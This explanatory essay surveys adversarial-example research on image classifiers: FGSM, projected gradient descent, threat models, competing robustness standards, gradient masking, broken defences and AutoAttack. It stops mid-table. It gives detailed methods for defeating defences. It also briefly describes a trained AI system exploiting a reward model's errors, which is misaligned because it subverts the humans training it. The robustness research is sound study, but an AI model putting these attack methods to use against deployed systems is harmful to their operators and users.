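# Has research on adversarial examples been on track to make learned functions fully robust?

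## Adversarial examples and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The alteration to the picture is usually too faint for a person to notice. Mądry's lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, give a typical case. A network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. When a specially computed noise pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the same network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, although a person still sees the same pig.

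### A classifier as a learned function

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur throughout this research. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each is 150,528 numbers. Early experiments also used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1.

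A classifier is a function f that takes such a list and returns a label. In a neural network, the function consists of many layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps between them. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network returns the class with the highest score. Training starts from arbitrary weights θ and adjusts them to reduce a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is large when the output for image x is far from the correct label y. The training program computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest), moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, and repeats this many times over the training images.

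The usual test of a learned function is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images kept out of training that it classifies correctly. Ordinary networks do well on this test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) started from networks that reached 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on ImageNet. But clean accuracy is an average over images from the same source as the training set. These images fill an extremely small part of the input space, which has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10, and a high average over them does not directly constrain the function's values right next to them.

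### The discovery of 2013

Researchers had generally assumed that a network which labels an image correctly would also label very similar images correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the slightly altered images that the network mislabelled. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r for which the network's output f(x + r) was l, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed to l.

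The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They altered a random selection of pictures so that AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time, classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Two further results made this finding more important. First, the networks tolerated a lot of random noise but not small changes in particular directions. MNIST digits under noise of standard deviation 1 are barely readable, yet accuracy on them was still 51%, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Second, the examples transfer between networks, so the weakness cannot be just an accident of one training run. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Changes computed against a network from the first half caused only 5.9% errors in a network from the second.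 Enlarging the changes to a size of 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, whereas random noise of that size caused under 3%.

Researchers already knew that classifiers could be deceived. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the field back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the e-mails. But nobody had expected how small the edits could be.

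### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that requires only that the input space have many dimensions.

A linear model computes one score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the score. If no single value may move by more than ε, the score changes most when every value moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score then shifts by ε × m × n.

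A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each weight has size 0.05 and ε is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness, the shift is 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. Suppose the model converts its score to a probability with a logistic curve and starts at a score of 2.4, or 92% for "yes". The shift lowers the score to −2.4, or 92% for "no". Each change is invisible and contributes less than 0.002, but they all move the score in the same direction. If their signs were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be around 0.09, some 55 times smaller, so random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

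Deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, since designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input (not the weights) can then stand in for w:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This method, called the fast gradient sign method, requires only one gradient computation. In its best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after a change of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, the method caused error rates of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. Two obvious remedies helped little. Networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still had error rates of 86% to 90%, and an ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples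 built against it.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's central assumption, that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear piece of the network's function. They did not, and the function bent more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. This counts against near-linearity as a literal description of deep networks. The arithmetic above is still exact for linear models, and many tiny coordinated changes can still add up in practice. Near-linearity is probably not the full cause of the weakness in deep networks, but it gives a reason to expect the weakness and a way to exploit it.

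### Threat models, norms and budgets

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only once someone specifies the attacks. Researchers do this with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model.

An untargeted attack tries to make the model output any wrong label, while a targeted attack tries to make it output a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, but they can be more informative on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by getting a German shepherd classified as a Doberman, which Athalye and colleagues point out is hardly a meaningful failure.

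The amount of change needs a measure, and two are standard.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: max(|η₁|, …, |ηₙ|). Every value may move up to the limit, all of them at once if the attacker likes.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(η₁² + … + ηₙ²). An attacker can spend it on a few large changes or on many small ones.

The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 (often written 0.031), so no colour value can change by more than 8 steps out of 255. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which is enough to change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values in an image by a little over 2 steps each. On ImageNet, some of the defences published in 2018 were claimed to be secure at the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, but the usual budget in later benchmarks is 4/255.

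Researchers use these measures for convenience. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no distance metric perfectly matches human perception of similarity, and they adopt the common ones largely because earlier work did. A small ℓ∞ change is nearly always harmless to a human viewer, but so are many larger ones, such as shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels, which alters many values by a lot.

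A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and Wagner defend white-box access as a realistic assumption, because an attacker who can query a model can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute, and rely on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the original model.

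For a fixed threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a network has 95% clean accuracy and an attacker can flip half of the correct answers within the budget, its robust accuracy is 47.5%. Testing with one attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might flip more answers.

### Projected gradient descent

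The 2013 search looked for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Most later work looks instead for the change that raises the loss most within a fixed size limit. Its standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses gradients as training does, but adjusts the image to raise the loss while holding the weights fixed. Researchers already had a version that replaced the one large gradient-sign step with several small ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) added random starting points and argued for PGD as the reference attack.

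On the 0-to-255 colour scale, for example, the attack might use an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and a step size α of 2 on an original image in which one colour value is 100.

1. **Random start.** Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every value. Ours may start anywhere from 92 to 108; say it lands on 105.
2. **Gradient-sign step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and keep only its signs. Every value moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. If the sign for ours is positive, it goes to 107.
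3. **Projection.** Return any value that has left the allowed box to the nearest point inside it. A second upward step would take ours to 109, so it goes back to 108. Values must also remain legal pixel values: one that began at 252 can rise only to 255. (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same clipping for the one-step method.)
4. **Repetition.** Go back to step 2 with the new image, for a set number of rounds.

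In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

PGD reduces to the one-step method if the attacker drops the random start and takes a single step of size ε. Taking several steps matters because the loss surface is curved. A direction that raises the loss at the original image may stop doing so halfway to the edge of the box, so PGD recomputes the direction at each step. In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of size 2, which allows 40 units of travel in a box 16 units wide, enough to reach any corner from any start. For an ℓ2 budget, the steps follow the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the total change to the allowed length.

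PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the box, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is good for the networks they tried, but it does not rule out an isolated higher peak that gradients do not lead to. It also assumes that the model has useful gradients, which some later defences removed. Variants of PGD nonetheless remain at the core of the standard tests for image classifiers in 2026, although the networks in these experiments are long obsolete.

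### The position in 2018

An undefended network had almost no robustness against attacks of this kind, so one with 95% clean accuracy could fall to almost 0% robust accuracy at the customary budget. Carlini and Wagner had already made ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks assign a wrong class of their choosing to 100% of the images they attacked. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any value averaged 0.019 even for the hardest target class, well within a budget of 0.031. In one extreme ImageNet case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough.

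Researchers had not settled what this meant. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged recent findings which suggested that adversarial attacks "may be an inherent weakness of deep learning models". But their own results from adversarial training, in which networks are trained on PGD's output, led them to hope that secure networks were "within reach". Athalye and colleagues, who had just broken most of one year's new defences, wrote only that "a complete solution has not yet been found". The weakness might well have been a defect in a young technique that better training would remove in a few years. It might also have been inherent in learning functions from examples, and in 2018 researchers could not tell from experiments which explanation was right.

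## What would count as a fully robust learned function

Whether better methods could remove this weakness depends partly on what would count as removing it. Researchers have used at least six standards, often without saying which one they were using. The standards cover different inputs and require different things of the model, so a network can meet one and completely fail another.

| Standard | What the model must do | Evidence that would meet it |
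|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy within a budget | Classify attacked images as accurately as unaltered ones, for changes up to a fixed ε | The strongest known attacks fail to lower its accuracy |
| Proof for each input | Keep the same answer throughout the region of allowed changes | A mathematical certificate for each image |
| Parity with people | Make no more errors on attacked images than people make | People and the model label the same attacked images |
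| Any label-preserving change | Answer correctly after every change that leaves the true label intact | Attackers with a free hand fail, and people judge the labels |
| Acceptable behaviour on every input | Never do anything catastrophic, whatever the input | A search, a proof or an inspection of the model that rules catastrophes out |
| Security in use | Resist practical exploitation as part of a working system | Capable and motivated attackers keep failing for years |

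### Accuracy and proof within a fixed budget

Most work on defences gives the attacker a fixed budget for changing the input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers using the same "standard rules", in which the attacker gets a random starting image and can make a change of norm at most ε. These rules make scoring easy, because a small enough change doesn't alter the correct label, so nobody has to look at the attacked images. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce them in 2014 as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions optimised the score directly, and they did not seem to carry over.

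Requiring robust accuracy to equal clean accuracy is too weak by itself. A classifier that labels every image "frog" has 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 10% robust accuracy at any perturbation budget. The standard should therefore also require clean accuracy to match that of the best ordinary networks.

The budget also has to stay small. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can set every pixel value to 0.5 and turn any photograph into the same grey square. A classifier gives that square one label, so it can be right for at most one of the ten classes, and no function can exceed 10% robust accuracy. The usual budget of 8/255 is about a sixteenth as large. Changes that small leave the correct label of nearly all images the same, so most of the gap between clean and robust accuracy is due to the model.

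Failed attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so researchers who work on certified defences want a proof, or certificate, for each image that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. The share of images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate is a lower bound. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. A certificate does not cover changes outside the budget or show that the model's original answer was right.

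An attacker could still easily fool a network that met both standards, using what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If clean and robust accuracy are both 95%, an attacker who may choose the image can submit ordinary, unaltered photographs until the network gets one wrong, which takes 20 tries on average. Many of the defences Gilmer and colleagues surveyed made this attack easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images.

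Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper prints his view separately. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it, and reuse it against other models. He thought designers should estimate how often an attacker will be present, because most systems will face attackers some, but not all, of the time.

### Parity with people

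A person still sees a pig in the slightly altered photograph of a pig, so human performance is a natural target. This target also accounts for the few images that stop looking like their original class even within the budget, since it would be unreasonable to fault a model for mistakes that people make too. The target for robust accuracy is then human accuracy on the same attacked images, which researchers have since measured for CIFAR-10.

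*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the hope behind this standard, which is that a system with human-level performance may have learned representations at least as good as a person's and may therefore be no easier to attack. FAR.AI's researchers doubted this would happen, partly because they had trained an adversary that reliably beat a superhuman Go program.

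The comparison is also uneven. An attacker uses the model's gradients to compute the altered image, while the human volunteers see an image that nobody designed to fool them. FAR.AI suggests that people may have adversarial examples of their own, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can measure a brain's gradients. There is some evidence for this in work cited by Gilmer and colleagues, in which altered images fooled people who had only a short time to look. So a model that matches people on images aimed at the model does as well under attack as people do when nobody is attacking them, which is a demanding result but not quite parity.

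Even real parity with humans would not make a learned function safe. People fall for disguises and scams, and FAR.AI points to cult members who have given up their possessions, liberty and sometimes their lives under other people's influence.

### Any change that preserves the label

Most real attackers have no reason to limit how much they change an input. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they need to preserve and looked for a realistic case of each kind.

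- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker must start from a given input, and nobody may be able to tell the altered version from the original. They found no convincing real case.
- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker may alter a given input at will as long as its content survives. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers put up with it.
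- **Non-suspicious input.** Anything will do if it looks genuine to a human observer. Someone whom a face-recognition system would turn away can wear any disguise that the guards do not notice.
- **Content-constrained input.** Anything will do if it delivers its payload, as with spam and malware.
- **Unconstrained input.** Anything at all will do, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

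Gilmer and colleagues had no example of the case that the standard rules fit most closely. Papers on defences often gave as their motivation an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked over. Knocking a sign down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and cars must cope with missing signs anyway. A specially printed licence plate is no better as an example. If software misreads the plate, the photograph may just go to a human reviewer, whereas a retractable cover or fake mud hides the plate from the reviewer too.

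These objections are much weaker against using small changes as evidence about what networks learn than against using them as a model of how criminals attack. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole, and agrees that "this is not a real threat". He thinks the example matters because it points to something fundamental about how all such models behave.

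A standard that fits real attackers better would require the right answer after any change that leaves the true label intact. Gilmer and colleagues applied this standard to the best defence of the time, an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Nobody had broken the network within that limit. Their attack altered only background pixels more than two steps from any bright stroke, so the digit stayed perfectly legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which had no access to the network's weights or training data, drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. As of 2026, no classifier of ordinary photographs is publicly known to meet the standard that this network failed.

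Showing that a model meets this standard would also be difficult. No formula can determine whether a change has preserved an image's content, and some of the best automatic measures of similarity are themselves neural networks, whose own robustness is in doubt. For this reason, a contest announced in 2018 that let attackers submit unrestricted images relied on human judges. As an easier substitute, Gilmer and colleagues suggested leaving some families of transformation out of training and testing the finished model on those. This measures how well robustness carries over to unfamiliar changes, though it cannot cover every change an attacker might think of.

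### Acceptable behaviour on every input

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has produced a standard that allows more wrong answers but covers more inputs. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. Under his standard, such a system may make mistakes, but it must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability.

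Each input x has a correct answer y(x) and a set of acceptable answers A(x). Full correctness requires f(x) = y(x) for every x. Christiano's criterion is weaker, requiring only that f(x) always be in A(x), which contains y(x) and usually many other answers. For example, an app that identifies mushrooms may call an edible one poisonous, or decline to answer, as long as it never calls a poisonous one edible. An app that always declined would meet this criterion, so here too the standard needs a second condition, that the model be useful on ordinary inputs.

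*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a self-driving car that receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. A flaw in the reward model also gives it 3 for circling the block whenever it sees a certain sequence of stickers on road signs. An attacker who uses these stickers can waste the passengers' time but cannot make the car crash. The car would therefore fail any test that requires correct behavior under attack, but it may well pass Christiano's test.

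He narrowed the target further, to failures in which the model uses its competence for a harmful end, and excluded ordinary mistakes. He saw three approaches: searching for catastrophic inputs and training on any that are found, proving that none exist, and inspecting the model's internal workings for signs of how it might fail.

As a search finds more of a system's failures, the remaining ones get harder to find. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year is about 31.5 million seconds, so a year's search would reach the 24th failure. A search a thousand times longer would reach only the 34th, and the system would then face situations in the world that the search never produced. Proof avoids this problem but requires a precise statement of what counts as catastrophic, which Christiano thought looked at first like an insurmountable obstacle.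 He still hoped that several partial methods would work in combination. One reader replied that developers might meet the standard and still have no strong argument that they had met it. This is a serious difficulty for a criterion that covers every possible input, and it applies even to the small version that Redwood Research later tried to meet with a language model.

### Security in use

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* deliberately sets a lower bar, counting adversarial robustness as solved "if systems cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes". Under this definition, attackers could still permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade. They could also divert most of a system's resources for a while, provided the damage is not permanent and they eventually run out of such tricks.

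The post gives probabilities for three outcomes, with transformative AI (AI that a large part of the world economy would come to depend on) as the dividing line.

| Robustness in this sense arrives | FAR.AI's probability, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

FAR.AI based the 20% on the chance of a sudden insight or of steady improvement alongside general capability. It considered a later solution most likely, because by then vulnerable systems would be costing people a lot of money and AI could do some of the research. It cites cryptography as a precedent. Codebreakers kept pace with new ciphers for decades, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, is still secure in practice as far as anyone knows. However, better machine learning also helps attackers,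 and the balance between attackers and defenders might never shift. FAR.AI acknowledges that its estimates are subjective. AI systems have become far more capable since March 2023, which leaves less time for the 20% outcome.

A reader of the post objected that the definition does not separate "cannot be exploited" from "will not be exploited". If nobody tries to exploit a system, no catastrophe follows, however fragile the system is. An AI that had taken over the world would also count as secure, because nobody would be left who could exploit it. The reader suspected that, for some people, this distinction nearly decides whether robustness research matters at all. It does change what counts as progress. Criminal penalties and restricted access could solve the problem on the "will not" reading without any change to the model, but they only reduce the number of attempts on the "cannot" reading.

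The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, a rate that would look excellent on any benchmark, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender needs q to be about 0.003%, or one success in 30,000 attempts. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would require roughly 89,000 trials without a successful attack, and the standard CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. The defender can instead limit the number of attempts. An attacker who gets three tries at a 1% chance succeeds about 3% of the time, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload.

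Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a failed image to a fixed classifier, which favours the defender. But attackers learn from their failures, and they can reuse and share any input that works.

The attacker can also be an AI system that is being trained. FAR.AI worried mainly about the helper models that developers use to train other AI systems. A reward model, for instance, scores a system's outputs in place of a human judge, and training pushes the system towards whatever scores well, including outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. In the discussion beneath *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a commenter argued that reward models do not need full robustness. If people keep checking the outputs and correcting the scores, the reward model only has to be right about what the system is currently doing, and poor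 robustness just means that more corrections are necessary. FAR.AI's side partly agreed, but replied that the number of corrections might grow exponentially. The commenter's evidence was that this kind of training worked well and was improving with larger models, which is reasonable evidence about systems whose outputs people can judge but weaker evidence about systems whose work is too difficult for people to check.

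### Whether a deployment needs a robust model

For many companies the sensible amount of robustness may be none. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the expected cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does no worse on attacked inputs than on others. Setting the two expected costs equal gives the largest sacrifice worth making:

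z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

If both kinds of error are equally bad, this reduces to z = pA. If an undefended model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even ignoring the expense of its extra training. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which a 2018 defence was preferable to an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

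The result depends heavily on assuming that a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary error. If it does 100 times as much, the same formula allows a sacrifice of almost 48 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. However, their assumption about attacked inputs favors the robust model, since existing robust models still fail on many of those inputs.

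They also argue that attackers usually have easier options. Someone with enough access to a hospital's systems to alter a scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. Malware authors can evade detectors with off-the-shelf tools that scramble a program's contents. Attackers who must guess a model's details also do much worse than white-box attackers, who know them fully. In one evaluation that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers who had to guess succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) likewise predicts that attackers will usually get in through insecure software, and CSET's *Securing AI* notes that published exploits tend to ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access.

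Measures outside the model can therefore provide much of the protection. A company can require a credit card for access, retrain its model every quarter so that old attacks stop working, or have people check a random sample of the model's predictions. Criminals in China once used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and issued them cryptographic keys.

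But some systems do face determined attackers, as Raff and colleagues themselves stress. They name governments, whose adversaries include other states, as well as banks, and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. One of their eight case studies concerns the antivirus firm Cylance, which sold its detector to the public, so outsiders could study it for as long as they liked. The outsiders found that malicious files could get past the detector if certain harmless-looking strings were added to them, and a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. Any developer who publishes a model's weights gives attackers the same opportunity to study it. Raff and colleagues also expect the need for robust models to spread, because as companies fix their ordinary security holes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

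## How robustness is measured, and why many claimed defences failed

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. Exact methods could distinguish these cases, but they are too slow for large networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020).

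A weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. Suppose a network classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly, and a perfect attacker could reduce this to 10%. If the developers' attack finds only a quarter of the possible errors, they will report a robust accuracy of 70%. Developers often test their own defences, and once their attack fails they have little incentive to look for a better one. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, which is harder than finding one that does.

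### Gradient masking

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a gradient that shows how to alter the image. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless for this but leaves adversarial examples within the budget. An attacker with another way to search can still find them. Athalye and colleagues identified three forms of masking that result from a defence's design, and developed a way around each.

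The first is shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. Small changes to a pixel usually leave its rounded value unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then stays where it started, and the evaluator records a failed attack. But because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original, the attacker can run the whole defence forwards, including the rounding, and then compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps it is accurate enough to find adversarial examples. The same method works for other components without useful gradients if the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly.

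Random gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network at random each time. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so an ordinary attack wanders about and seems to fail. The remedy is to attack the average behaviour. If t is a random transformation of the image x, then

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the attacker can estimate the gradient of the average by averaging the gradients of many draws. With 25 independent draws, the noise falls to a fifth.

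Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in defences that run a network in a loop, for example to clean up an image before classifying it. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per pass. If each pass halves the gradient, fifty passes multiply it by about 10⁻¹⁵. If each pass multiplies it by 1.5, fifty passes multiply it by more than 600 million. An attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

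Masking can also happen by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes how an overconfident network can defeat PGD. Attackers usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss approaches zero as p approaches 1. If a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 4 and the other class a score of 0, p is 98%. Multiplying every score by 50 gives 200 and 0, and p is now so close to 1 that a computer using ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1 and returns a gradient of zero. The network still assigns the same label to every image, so it is no more robust, but PGD no longer works on it. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network in nearly this condition, and dividing its scores by a constant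 made PGD far more effective.

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- A single large step does better than many small ones.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more.
- An attacker with no limit on the changes still fails on some images, although such an attacker could replace the image entirely.
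- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not produce more errors.

### The broken defences of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. Six of those failed completely, keeping between 0% and 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. These figures are for the defences alone, though some also had versions that included adversarial training. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy, but only because flaws in its implementation hindered the attack. In theory, the principle behind it gave no protection.

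Both defences without masking were forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that budget. So only one of the eight defences tested on photographs was substantially robust to a competent attack.

The lesson was that developers should test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected recommended practices for doing this and observed that most papers proposing defences were "quickly shown to be incorrect". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of new defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

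The results did not improve accordingly. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke them all. They reported on every defence they had selected, so the result does not come from omitting defences that withstood attack. Most of the defences added no robustness over an undefended or standard baseline model. The team sent its findings to the developers of each defence, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

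These attacks used only well-known tools and were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Another common error was to maximise a quantity that did not correspond to success. For example, a defence might combine a classifier with a detector for altered images. An attacker might then add up two scores, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector, even though both must be positive for the attack to succeed. An image that scores 10 and −1 totals 9, but the detector catches it, while an image that scores 2 and 2 succeeds with a total of only 4. Even a perfect search for the highest total would choose the wrong image, and the evaluator would conclude that the defence works.

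Several developers had also combined their defence with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues often found it less robust than adversarial training by itself. If a defence hampers the attack that supplies the training examples, the network trains on weak examples and doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein had the more modest aim of creating a fixed test that needs no tuning and that every new defence should pass as a minimum. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts a defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

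The first is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. It starts with steps twice the size of the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. This corrects a common mistake, because PGD with a badly chosen step size can stop improving after a few steps, however long it runs.

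The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, which corrects for overconfident networks. If z_y is the score of the correct class, the basic form of the loss is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so inflating the scores alone can't mask the gradients. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

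The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the highest loss within a fixed size limit, and it still works on some networks with masked gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that improve the attack, judging by the network's scores, so it can succeed where gradients are missing or misleading.

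The following results for five CIFAR-10 networks, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031, show why all four are useful. One network is from Mądry and colleagues, and the others are from teams led by Atzmon, Xiao, Pang and Chan. Apart from clean accuracy, each figure is a robust accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Developers' claim | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
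|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
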